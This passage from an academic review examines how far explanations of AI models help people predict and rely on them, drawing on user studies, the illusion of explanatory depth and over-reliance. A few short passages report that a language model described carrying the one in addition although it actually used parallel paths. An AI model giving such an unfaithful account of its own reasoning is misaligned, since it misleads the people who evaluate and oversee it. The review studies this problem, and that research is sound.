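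Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it well. On ordinary flats, participants who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-fact version without weights. Everyone would have done better by copying its predictions. The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

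This is probably because the weights distracted participants from the flat. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. These results suggest that understanding a model better does not automatically lead people to rely on it appropriately, because they also have to notice which inputs it handles badly.

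### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The largest of these experiments with images found that the value of an explanation depends heavily on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of heatmap in three situations:

- A network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- A network distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape.
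- A network often confused two species of fox, the kit fox and the red fox.

Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. They never saw explanations of the test photographs, but they could look back at the photographs they had studied. Each person saw only one kind of explanation or none, which avoids the practice effect in Hase and Bansal's design. Another group saw heatmaps made without reference to the network, to check whether people do better just because a heatmap makes them look more closely.

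Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) later ran the same test in *CRAFT*, using concepts that had names or could be given them instead of plain heatmaps. CRAFT cuts the photographs that a network gives the same label into smaller pieces and looks for a few patterns of activation that can be added together to give each piece's activations. People can work out what concept a pattern stands for by looking at the pieces in which it is strongest. CRAFT measures how much a pattern matters by varying its strength and seeing how much the network's output changes. It can also draw a separate heatmap for each concept. When a network labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel", the two main concepts CRAFT found were dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people using shovels.

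The table gives the share of the network's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. ACE is an older method for finding concepts.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
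| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts with heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky and wolf result is this section's best evidence for premise 4, that people who receive a high-level description can reason correctly about the model. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so participants who simply named the correct animal would have scored only 50 per cent. Those who saw CRAFT's concepts and heatmaps predicted almost every answer the network gave. But the case was unusually easy, because the network relied on one thing that everybody recognises. The CRAFT groups also took part later than the others, and Fel and colleagues compared them with the earlier figures, so differences between the participants could explain some of the 33-percentage-point advantage, though hardly all of it.

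No explanation helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that this was because heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the shape or the size of the ears mattered. In support of this, the researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two categories looked more alike. But CRAFT was designed to supply the missing information, and it did no better. Perhaps pieces of fox ear are too similar for people to see what distinguishes one concept from another, which would be a failure of understanding. Or perhaps the network's confusion doesn't follow any pattern that familiar concepts could capture, which would be a failure of premise 3. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

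Colin and colleagues also tested whether more faithful heatmaps are more useful. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that a heatmap marked as most important and recording how far the network's score fell. Heatmaps that did well on this measure didn't help people more, and for the wolves and leaves, some of the least useful heatmaps had the best faithfulness scores. This is weak evidence of a conflict between faithfulness and usefulness, because the study compared only six methods and deletion is a crude measure whose result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Still, these faithfulness scores alone don't show that an explanation helps people.

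### Synthetic pictures and photographs

People can also try to predict what happens inside a network. When Olah and his colleagues studied curve detectors in InceptionV1, they generated synthetic images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn about the same network from such images. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one group of units, then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it.

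The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same units. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. Without any images to guide them, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, and people who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't.

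People did better with photographs than with synthetic images, even though the synthetic images show what activates the units most, without the incidental contents of a photograph. This supports premise 1, because photographs show familiar things. But the new pictures were also photographs, so people may have matched them by their general appearance. The researchers also made the task as easy as possible by choosing photographs with extremely high or low activations, so neither figure shows how well people would do with the many photographs in between.

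Comments on this study prompted several of the same researchers to test whether people understand what *causes* the activations, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a task of this kind with 191 participants. They see two copies of one photograph, each with a patch over a different part, and choose the copy that activates the unit more. Because the copies are otherwise identical, general appearance is little help, and people have to know which part of the picture the unit responds to. This makes the task closer to an interchange intervention.

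### What people have to bring themselves

The flats and the wolves raise the question of when an explanation can help people notice a model's mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, approach it mathematically. They distinguish three things a person might understand about an input *x*:

- the right answer, *f*(*x*)
- the model's answer, *g*(*x*)
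- whether the model is wrong, *z*(*x*), which is 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) and 0 otherwise

A *decision boundary* is the rule that separates inputs with one answer from inputs with another. The task's boundary is given by *f* and the model's by *g*. Most explanations are calculated from the model alone, so they can contain information about *g* that helps people predict the model's answers, but no information about *f* beyond what the model already has. Chen and colleagues prove that once people have seen the model's answer, such an explanation can't help them find the right answer or recognise a mistake unless they have their own intuitions about the task. Without such intuitions, a person working with the model can't outperform it.

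Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation that highlights "basketball" can teach the alien that the model puts articles containing this string of letters under sport. The alien can't tell whether that is sensible, but a person can, and would become suspicious if the model had relied on the word "Tuesday" instead.

The proof assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give, so the explanation contains no unused evidence. An explanation might still show that the answer was a close call. If the woodpecker classifier's total is 2.1, barely above the threshold, even somebody who knows nothing about birds might trust the answer less, but their best guess would still be "woodpecker".

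Chen and colleagues also tested how intuitions affect agreement with a model. They asked 242 people to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000, based on that person's age and education. Participants saw a prediction, supposedly from a model, and which of the two facts had mattered more. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the names of the facts with "feature A" and "feature B", which left them little basis for their own judgement. This group agreed with the prediction 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names.

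The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. One profile described someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and the model predicted a high income. For profiles like this, participants agreed with the prediction 91 per cent of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84 per cent if it highlighted age. The prediction was the same in both cases, so the explanation must have caused this small difference. When the prediction went against people's intuitions, agreement fell to 25 per cent or less, whichever fact the explanation highlighted.

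The experiment shows that people are more likely to agree with a model when an explanation fits their intuitions. It can't show whether those intuitions made people more accurate, because the researchers invented the profiles and there were no true incomes to compare with. Relying on intuition is useful if the model tends to be wrong when its reasons look odd, as with the network that recognised wolves by the snow. But an odd reason is sometimes a good one. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helps a model to identify fakes, partly because people who make up a review tend to leave out specific details. Someone who thinks the word is irrelevant would reject some of the model's correct answers.

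People detect mistakes by noticing that an explanation clashes with what they know, so researchers must allow a faithful explanation to look wrong. If they select explanations for being intuitive, as Freiesleben and König fear, they remove the clash. If a model relied on snow to identify a wolf, an explanation that marked the wolf's ears would win more agreement than one that marked the snow, but its readers couldn't discover the problem. Using familiar terms doesn't hide mistakes in this way. "It relied on the snow" is easy to understand because everybody knows what snow is, and useful because everybody knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

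### When a language model explains itself

All of these experiments used image classifiers or small models for simple predictions. Language models can write their own explanations, which are easy to read but no easier to trust. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three common forms of explanation: highlighted words in the input, ordinary sentences, and *chains of thought*, in which the model writes out steps of reasoning before its answer. Sun wants evaluators to check separately whether an explanation is faithful, whether it seems understandable, and whether it helps people achieve their goals.

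Researchers can adapt counterfactual simulation to explanations written in sentences. Suppose a model judges the claim "The bridge opened in 1932" to be false and explains that the source gives the date as 1934. A reader should infer that the model would accept the claim if the source gave the date as 1932. Researchers can test this by changing the date in the source. If the model still rejects the claim, the explanation has misled the reader, even if it sounded sensible. Repeating the test with many different changes shows how often readers can infer an answer from the explanation, and how often that answer matches the model's. Researchers need both measures because readers can make few predictions from a vague explanation, such as "the evidence doesn't support the claim", and so will make few wrong ones.

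A false explanation can pass this test if the model is usually right. The language model that Lindsey and colleagues studied described carrying the one when it added 36 and 59, although it had used two parallel paths. Someone who believed the description would predict 95, and the right sum for almost any other pair of numbers. To expose the false explanation, researchers would need problems that the model gets wrong. If the model carried the one, forgetting to do so would turn 36 + 59 into 85 but couldn't affect 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. If instead one path estimates the sum and the other supplies the last digit, a bad estimate could make either sum wrong by ten.

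Chains of thought add a difficulty, because a reader may follow every step and still not know which steps affected the answer. To test this, researchers could alter or delete one step, let the model continue from there, and ask readers to predict whether the final answer changes. Readers who understood only the argument would expect every logically necessary step to matter, while those who understood the model would know which steps it could do without. The test requires a reliable record of which steps mattered, and researchers can't assume they have one. In part of the thesis, Sun checks how reliable existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are.

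Sun's thesis also includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's fact-checking verdicts. The study doesn't measure simulatability. Someone who only wants to know when a bridge opened can read in the source that it was 1934, without learning anything about how the model reached its verdict.

### Models in place of people

Since tests with people take time, researchers often automate the evaluation. Sun's thesis combines human evaluation with an automated framework for highlighted words. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model use descriptions of units to predict which passages would activate them. Before teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues checked that a weaker version of the program could learn them. In the last two tests, a second model takes the place of the person in a simulatability experiment.

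Cost is a weaker reason for this than it seems. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on people in one of their three situations costs about $50. But experts such as doctors are much more expensive and harder to recruit, and no team could pay people to check millions of features in a large language model.

A second model can succeed where people would fail. It doesn't get tired, so it wouldn't overlook concepts in a long list as Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants did, and eight weights wouldn't overwhelm it. It could also pick up clues to the answer that people would miss, such as slightly different wording in explanations of positive and negative reviews. Its intuitions about the task may also differ from people's. Chen and colleagues argue that these intuitions determine whether an explanation helps anyone find mistakes. If they're right, testing a language model that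 has extensive information about foxes can't show what a person who has never heard of a kit fox would learn.

A second model is more useful for screening concepts before a test with people, which is how Schut and colleagues used theirs. This screening can discard a good concept, because a person might easily learn one that the second model fails to learn. But the final test still involves people, so this mistake wouldn't give the researchers false confidence in a bad concept.

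Researchers could test how far to trust a stand-in for people by repeating experiments whose human results are already known. The stand-in should predict the husky network far better with CRAFT's explanations than without them, but the explanations should not improve its predictions of the fox network. It should also do worse with eight visible weights than with none. If it predicted the flat prices perfectly from the eight weights, it would be calculating better than people do, so it would be a poor guide to what they understand.

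## Why do people think they understand an explanation when they do not?

People overrate how well they understand almost anything that has a mechanism, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Asking people whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out if they do, even though it is the easiest.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named and demonstrated the illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

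1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

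Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. In two of the studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole cause. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* again found that people overrate their understanding of devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

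The second rating might fall for other reasons, though. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues point out in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) that people often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves. Being asked again may also suggest to them that they exaggerated. Two of their three experiments therefore included a group that explained nothing. Trying to explain still lowered people's ratings, but it also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't explained. For example, after struggling to explain how a zipper works, people said they knew less about how snow forms.

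This casts doubt on the usual account, in which people discover particular gaps in their knowledge as they write. They may just end up feeling ignorant in general. If so, some of them will also lower their ratings for things they do understand, so a lower rating won't always be more accurate.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes of the illusion, one of which is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. Someone who learns from an object-centred explanation that the woodpecker classifier uses "red crown" and "bark" may feel they understand it, without knowing which counts for more or what total it needs. People also confuse a device's purpose with its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is pairing a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" They want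 to know which buttons to press, and an answer about radio waves would not help them.

### Explanations of loan decisions

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the same illusion with explanations of an AI model. Participants played private lenders who saw loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each request, such as the borrower's credit history and number of dependents.

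The explanations came from SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs:

predicted risk = average risk + sum of the contributions

The average was 32 per cent. Participants saw a table of 16 requests, with facts that raised the risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load new requests, or invent one and see the model's prediction.

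Every contribution in such a table can be correct and still mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model gives a risk of 70 per cent to self-employed people in the countryside and 30 per cent to everyone else. Half of all borrowers are self-employed, half live in the countryside, and the two facts are unrelated, so the average risk is 40 per cent. SHAP considers the facts in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes:

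| Borrower | Average | Self-employed | Where they live | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, countryside | 40% | +15 | +15 | 70% |
| Self-employed, town | 40% | +5 | −15 | 30% |

If this borrower took a salaried job, the risk would stay at 30 per cent, because self-employment affects this model's output only for borrowers in the countryside. A reader of the second row would probably expect the risk to fall, but the 5 points are an average over one case where self-employment affects the output and one where it doesn't.

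Participants in the real study noticed that the facts interacted, but often misjudged how much. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, but missed that another fact also mattered. Some assumed that each additional dependent must push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when one didn't.

Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, once with 40 people supervised by a moderator over video and once with 107 people working alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The table gives the average ratings and, where reported, the average time spent on each stage.

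| After this stage | Supervised | Time | Online | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | – | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 9.8 min | 4.75 | 3.8 min |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 10.9 min | 4.61 | 6.7 min |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 7.1 min | 4.63 | 3.3 min |
| Seeing which answers were right | 3.73 | – | 3.64 | – |

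The explanations made the online participants feel better informed, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they saw any. Sixty-three per cent of the supervised participants and 72 per cent of the online ones gave a lower rating at the end than they had after exploring the explanations.

Their scores suggest that they were right to lower it. Out of eight questions, the supervised group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online group 2.66, while random guessing would give 1.86. Even this small advantage may not have come from the explanations. Most people could guess that a bad credit history raises the risk, and nobody took the test without explanations for comparison.

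The study had no group that only rated its understanding several times, so Meyers and colleagues' objection applies to it. But the online ratings hardly changed over three stages, then fell by a whole point when people saw their results. Repetition alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Discouragement might have contributed, since the test was hard. Online participants lowered their ratings even when they got five of eight answers right, well above the average.

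### Detail that persuades

Giving people a low-level explanation instead may not prevent the illusion, because low-level detail is itself appealing. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people prefer scientific explanations that include reductive information (information from a more basic science), even when it is logically irrelevant to what is being explained.

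An equivalent explanation for the woodpecker classifier would be "It answered 'woodpecker' because its units multiplied their inputs by weights and passed on the activations." This is true of both the original classifier and the altered one, for every photograph, so it can't explain why either gave this answer. A reader might still find it more scientific than "it saw a red crown". Even relevant low-level detail can fail to inform people, as it did when they could see the eight weights of the model for apartment prices.

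People can feel that they understand something better even when they receive no explanation. Brown University (2016) describes an experiment in which 257 volunteers read short descriptions of phenomena, with a reminder that a description isn't an explanation. Those who were told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. The difference is small, but the assurance contained no information about how the phenomenon worked. A company that tells its customers "our engineers fully understand this model" might have a similar effect.

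### Reading a model as a person

Familiar explanations risk misleading people in a way that a list of weights doesn't. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people make sense of non-human processes by comparing them to human behaviour. People do this even with simple moving shapes. In a study they cite, both computer science students on AI courses and people without that training compared AI systems to humans, and the effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language.

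Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump and left the road. Jacovi and colleagues expect people to sort this story into the categories they use for human actions:

- The *internal representation* is how the software represented the world, with a speed limit of 50.
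- The *representation causes* are what led to it, namely the sign, the camera and the debris.
- The *external cause* is the bump, which affected the accident but not what the software represented.
- A *contrast case* is a similar situation with a different outcome, such as last week's drive on the same road with a clean camera.

If an explanation leaves one of these out, people fill the gap, usually with what a person would have thought or done. Suppose the company says only that "the car thought the limit was 50". A human driver who misread a sign would still slow down if they saw children near the road, so readers may assume that the car would too, although nothing in the explanation supports this.

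People can read human reasons into even highlighted words. A person might mark a passage because it is important, because it is hard to remember or because they disagree with it. A reader who sees a model's highlights has to guess what they mean, and will probably draw on these same reasons.

The risk is greater with language models because their explanations are in the first person and describe human methods. Anthropic's model produced the explanation that it had carried the one, which is what most readers would have done, so they had little reason to doubt it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could also enlarge the illusion because people who can easily get an answer from a search engine or an AI may come to feel that they already know it, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

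Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it leaves people with a *coherent* idea of the model, meaning one that further observations don't contradict. They regard faithfulness as helpful for this but not strictly necessary. This standard is lenient enough that an unfaithful explanation can meet it. For the classifier that relies on bark, "It saw a red crown" is coherent until somebody tests the classifier on a photograph of a woodpecker on a feeder, with no bark in view. An explanation can therefore seem coherent only because nobody has looked for contradictions, and people who feel that they understand have little reason to look.

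### Trust in a faulty model

A misleading explanation does more harm when it leads people to act on a bad model. In *"How Do I Fool You?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that a plausible but misleading explanation raised people's trust in a faulty model.

Someone selling the bark classifier could deceive buyers with a true statement. The seller could report that it calls nearly every red-crowned bird in the test photographs a woodpecker, and buyers would infer that it looks at the crown. Freiesleben and König note that researchers have repeatedly manipulated popular explanation methods to produce whatever explanation they wanted. They think that no single trick would work on every method, so comparing several would offer some protection, but users would then have several explanations to interpret. They also object to building trust as a goal. An explanation should give people grounds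 for deciding whether to trust a model, and it should make them trust a faulty model less.

Researchers can easily miss over-reliance on wrong advice if they look only at how often people end up with the right answer. Consider the cases in which a person and a model initially disagree and one of them is right. If *r* is the share of these in which the model is right, *a* is how often people switch to the model's answer when it is right, and *b* is how often they switch when it is wrong, then

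accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose that when people disagree with a model, they switch to its answer 60 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and that a persuasive explanation raises this to 80 per cent. If the model is right in 80 per cent of the disagreements, accuracy rises from 56 to 68 per cent, and the explanation seems to help. If the model is right in only 40 per cent of them, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 48 to 44 per cent. The explanation didn't help people tell good advice from bad in either case, because the switching rates when the model was right (*a*) and when it was wrong (*b*) stayed equal. Appropriate reliance needs a high *a* and a low *b*, so a study has to report both.

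By this measure, the plain statements in the skin cancer experiment helped little, because *a* and *b* were nearly equal for the people who read them.

### Remedies and their costs

Asking people to explain the model in their own words is the classic way to expose the illusion. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, this led 48 per cent of the supervised participants to lower their ratings of their own understanding, but only 25 per cent of the online ones, whose average fall wasn't statistically significant. The supervised group also spent about four minutes longer writing. The groups differed in other ways, since one came from a university mailing list and the other from a website for paid participants, but Chromik and colleagues plausibly conclude that the exercise works only for people willing to make the effort. It is also time-consuming, as the supervised participants spent longer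 writing about the model than exploring it.

Gaviria and Corredor had students rate their understanding of historical events while remembering patterns and syllables. Making the memory tasks harder didn't directly increase the illusion of understanding, but students who did worse on them showed a stronger illusion. This link comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. If it is real, a loan officer with a long queue may be more prone to the illusion than a study volunteer in a quiet room.

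Predicting the model's answers takes people less time than writing, but prediction alone did not correct their self-assessment. Their ratings of their own understanding rose slightly after the eight questions, then fell when they saw which answers they had got wrong. This was the only step that lowered ratings in both groups. Together, the writing and the questions took the online participants about 10 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for exploring the explanations. Most participants said the procedure helped them judge their own understanding (85 per cent of the supervised group and 69 per cent of the online group). They didn't take a second test, so it is unknown whether the procedure also improved their understanding. One supervised participant thought repeating the whole task would have taught him much more.

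Other measures take less effort. Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that a test was coming, which made the later drop in ratings smaller but didn't remove it, according to a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). A warning takes only a sentence, so it may be worth including even if it only partly corrects the illusion. Asking specifically about the mechanism is just as easy and also lowers people's ratings of their understanding, judging by the title of *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. By contrast, when Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) encouraged people to pay attention to relations in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, the participants' explanations were still shallow. A good analogy may therefore not cure the illusion, since analogies also work by drawing attention to relations.

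These measures target people's confidence in their understanding, but lowering it doesn't guarantee that they will rely less on the model. Somebody who concludes that they don't understand a model might ignore it, or might defer to it completely because it seems cleverer than they are. Chromik and colleagues didn't ask their participants to decide on any loans, so they didn't test how confidence affects reliance.

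One way to try to reduce people's reliance on a model is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the model's. This seemed to help in the experiments with New York flats, but the comparison is between separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed. Committing first isn't enough, because all five groups in the skin cancer study did so and still abandoned their own answer more than half the time when the AI was wrong. It also requires an extra judgement for every case, which takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save, and it helps only people who know enough to have an opinion.

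Reading a warning about where an explanation stops holding takes people almost no effort, and the researchers' note about the flat with three bathrooms shows that such a warning can work. The researchers knew this flat was unusual because they had invented it, but a company would need a reliable way to detect unusual cases among thousands. Attaching the same warning to every prediction wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't help anyone find the cases that need checking.

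Developers can also show people the model's failures next to its successes. For the bark classifier, a photograph of a woodpecker on a feeder, labelled "not a woodpecker", would correct the wrong idea faster than a paragraph about weights. Jacovi and colleagues similarly recommend that people explore contrast cases, revising their idea of the model whenever a case contradicts it, until they find no more contradictions. They support this with psychological theory and a qualitative review of existing methods, not with a trial. Each round takes time, and they think society or regulators should decide how many are enough.
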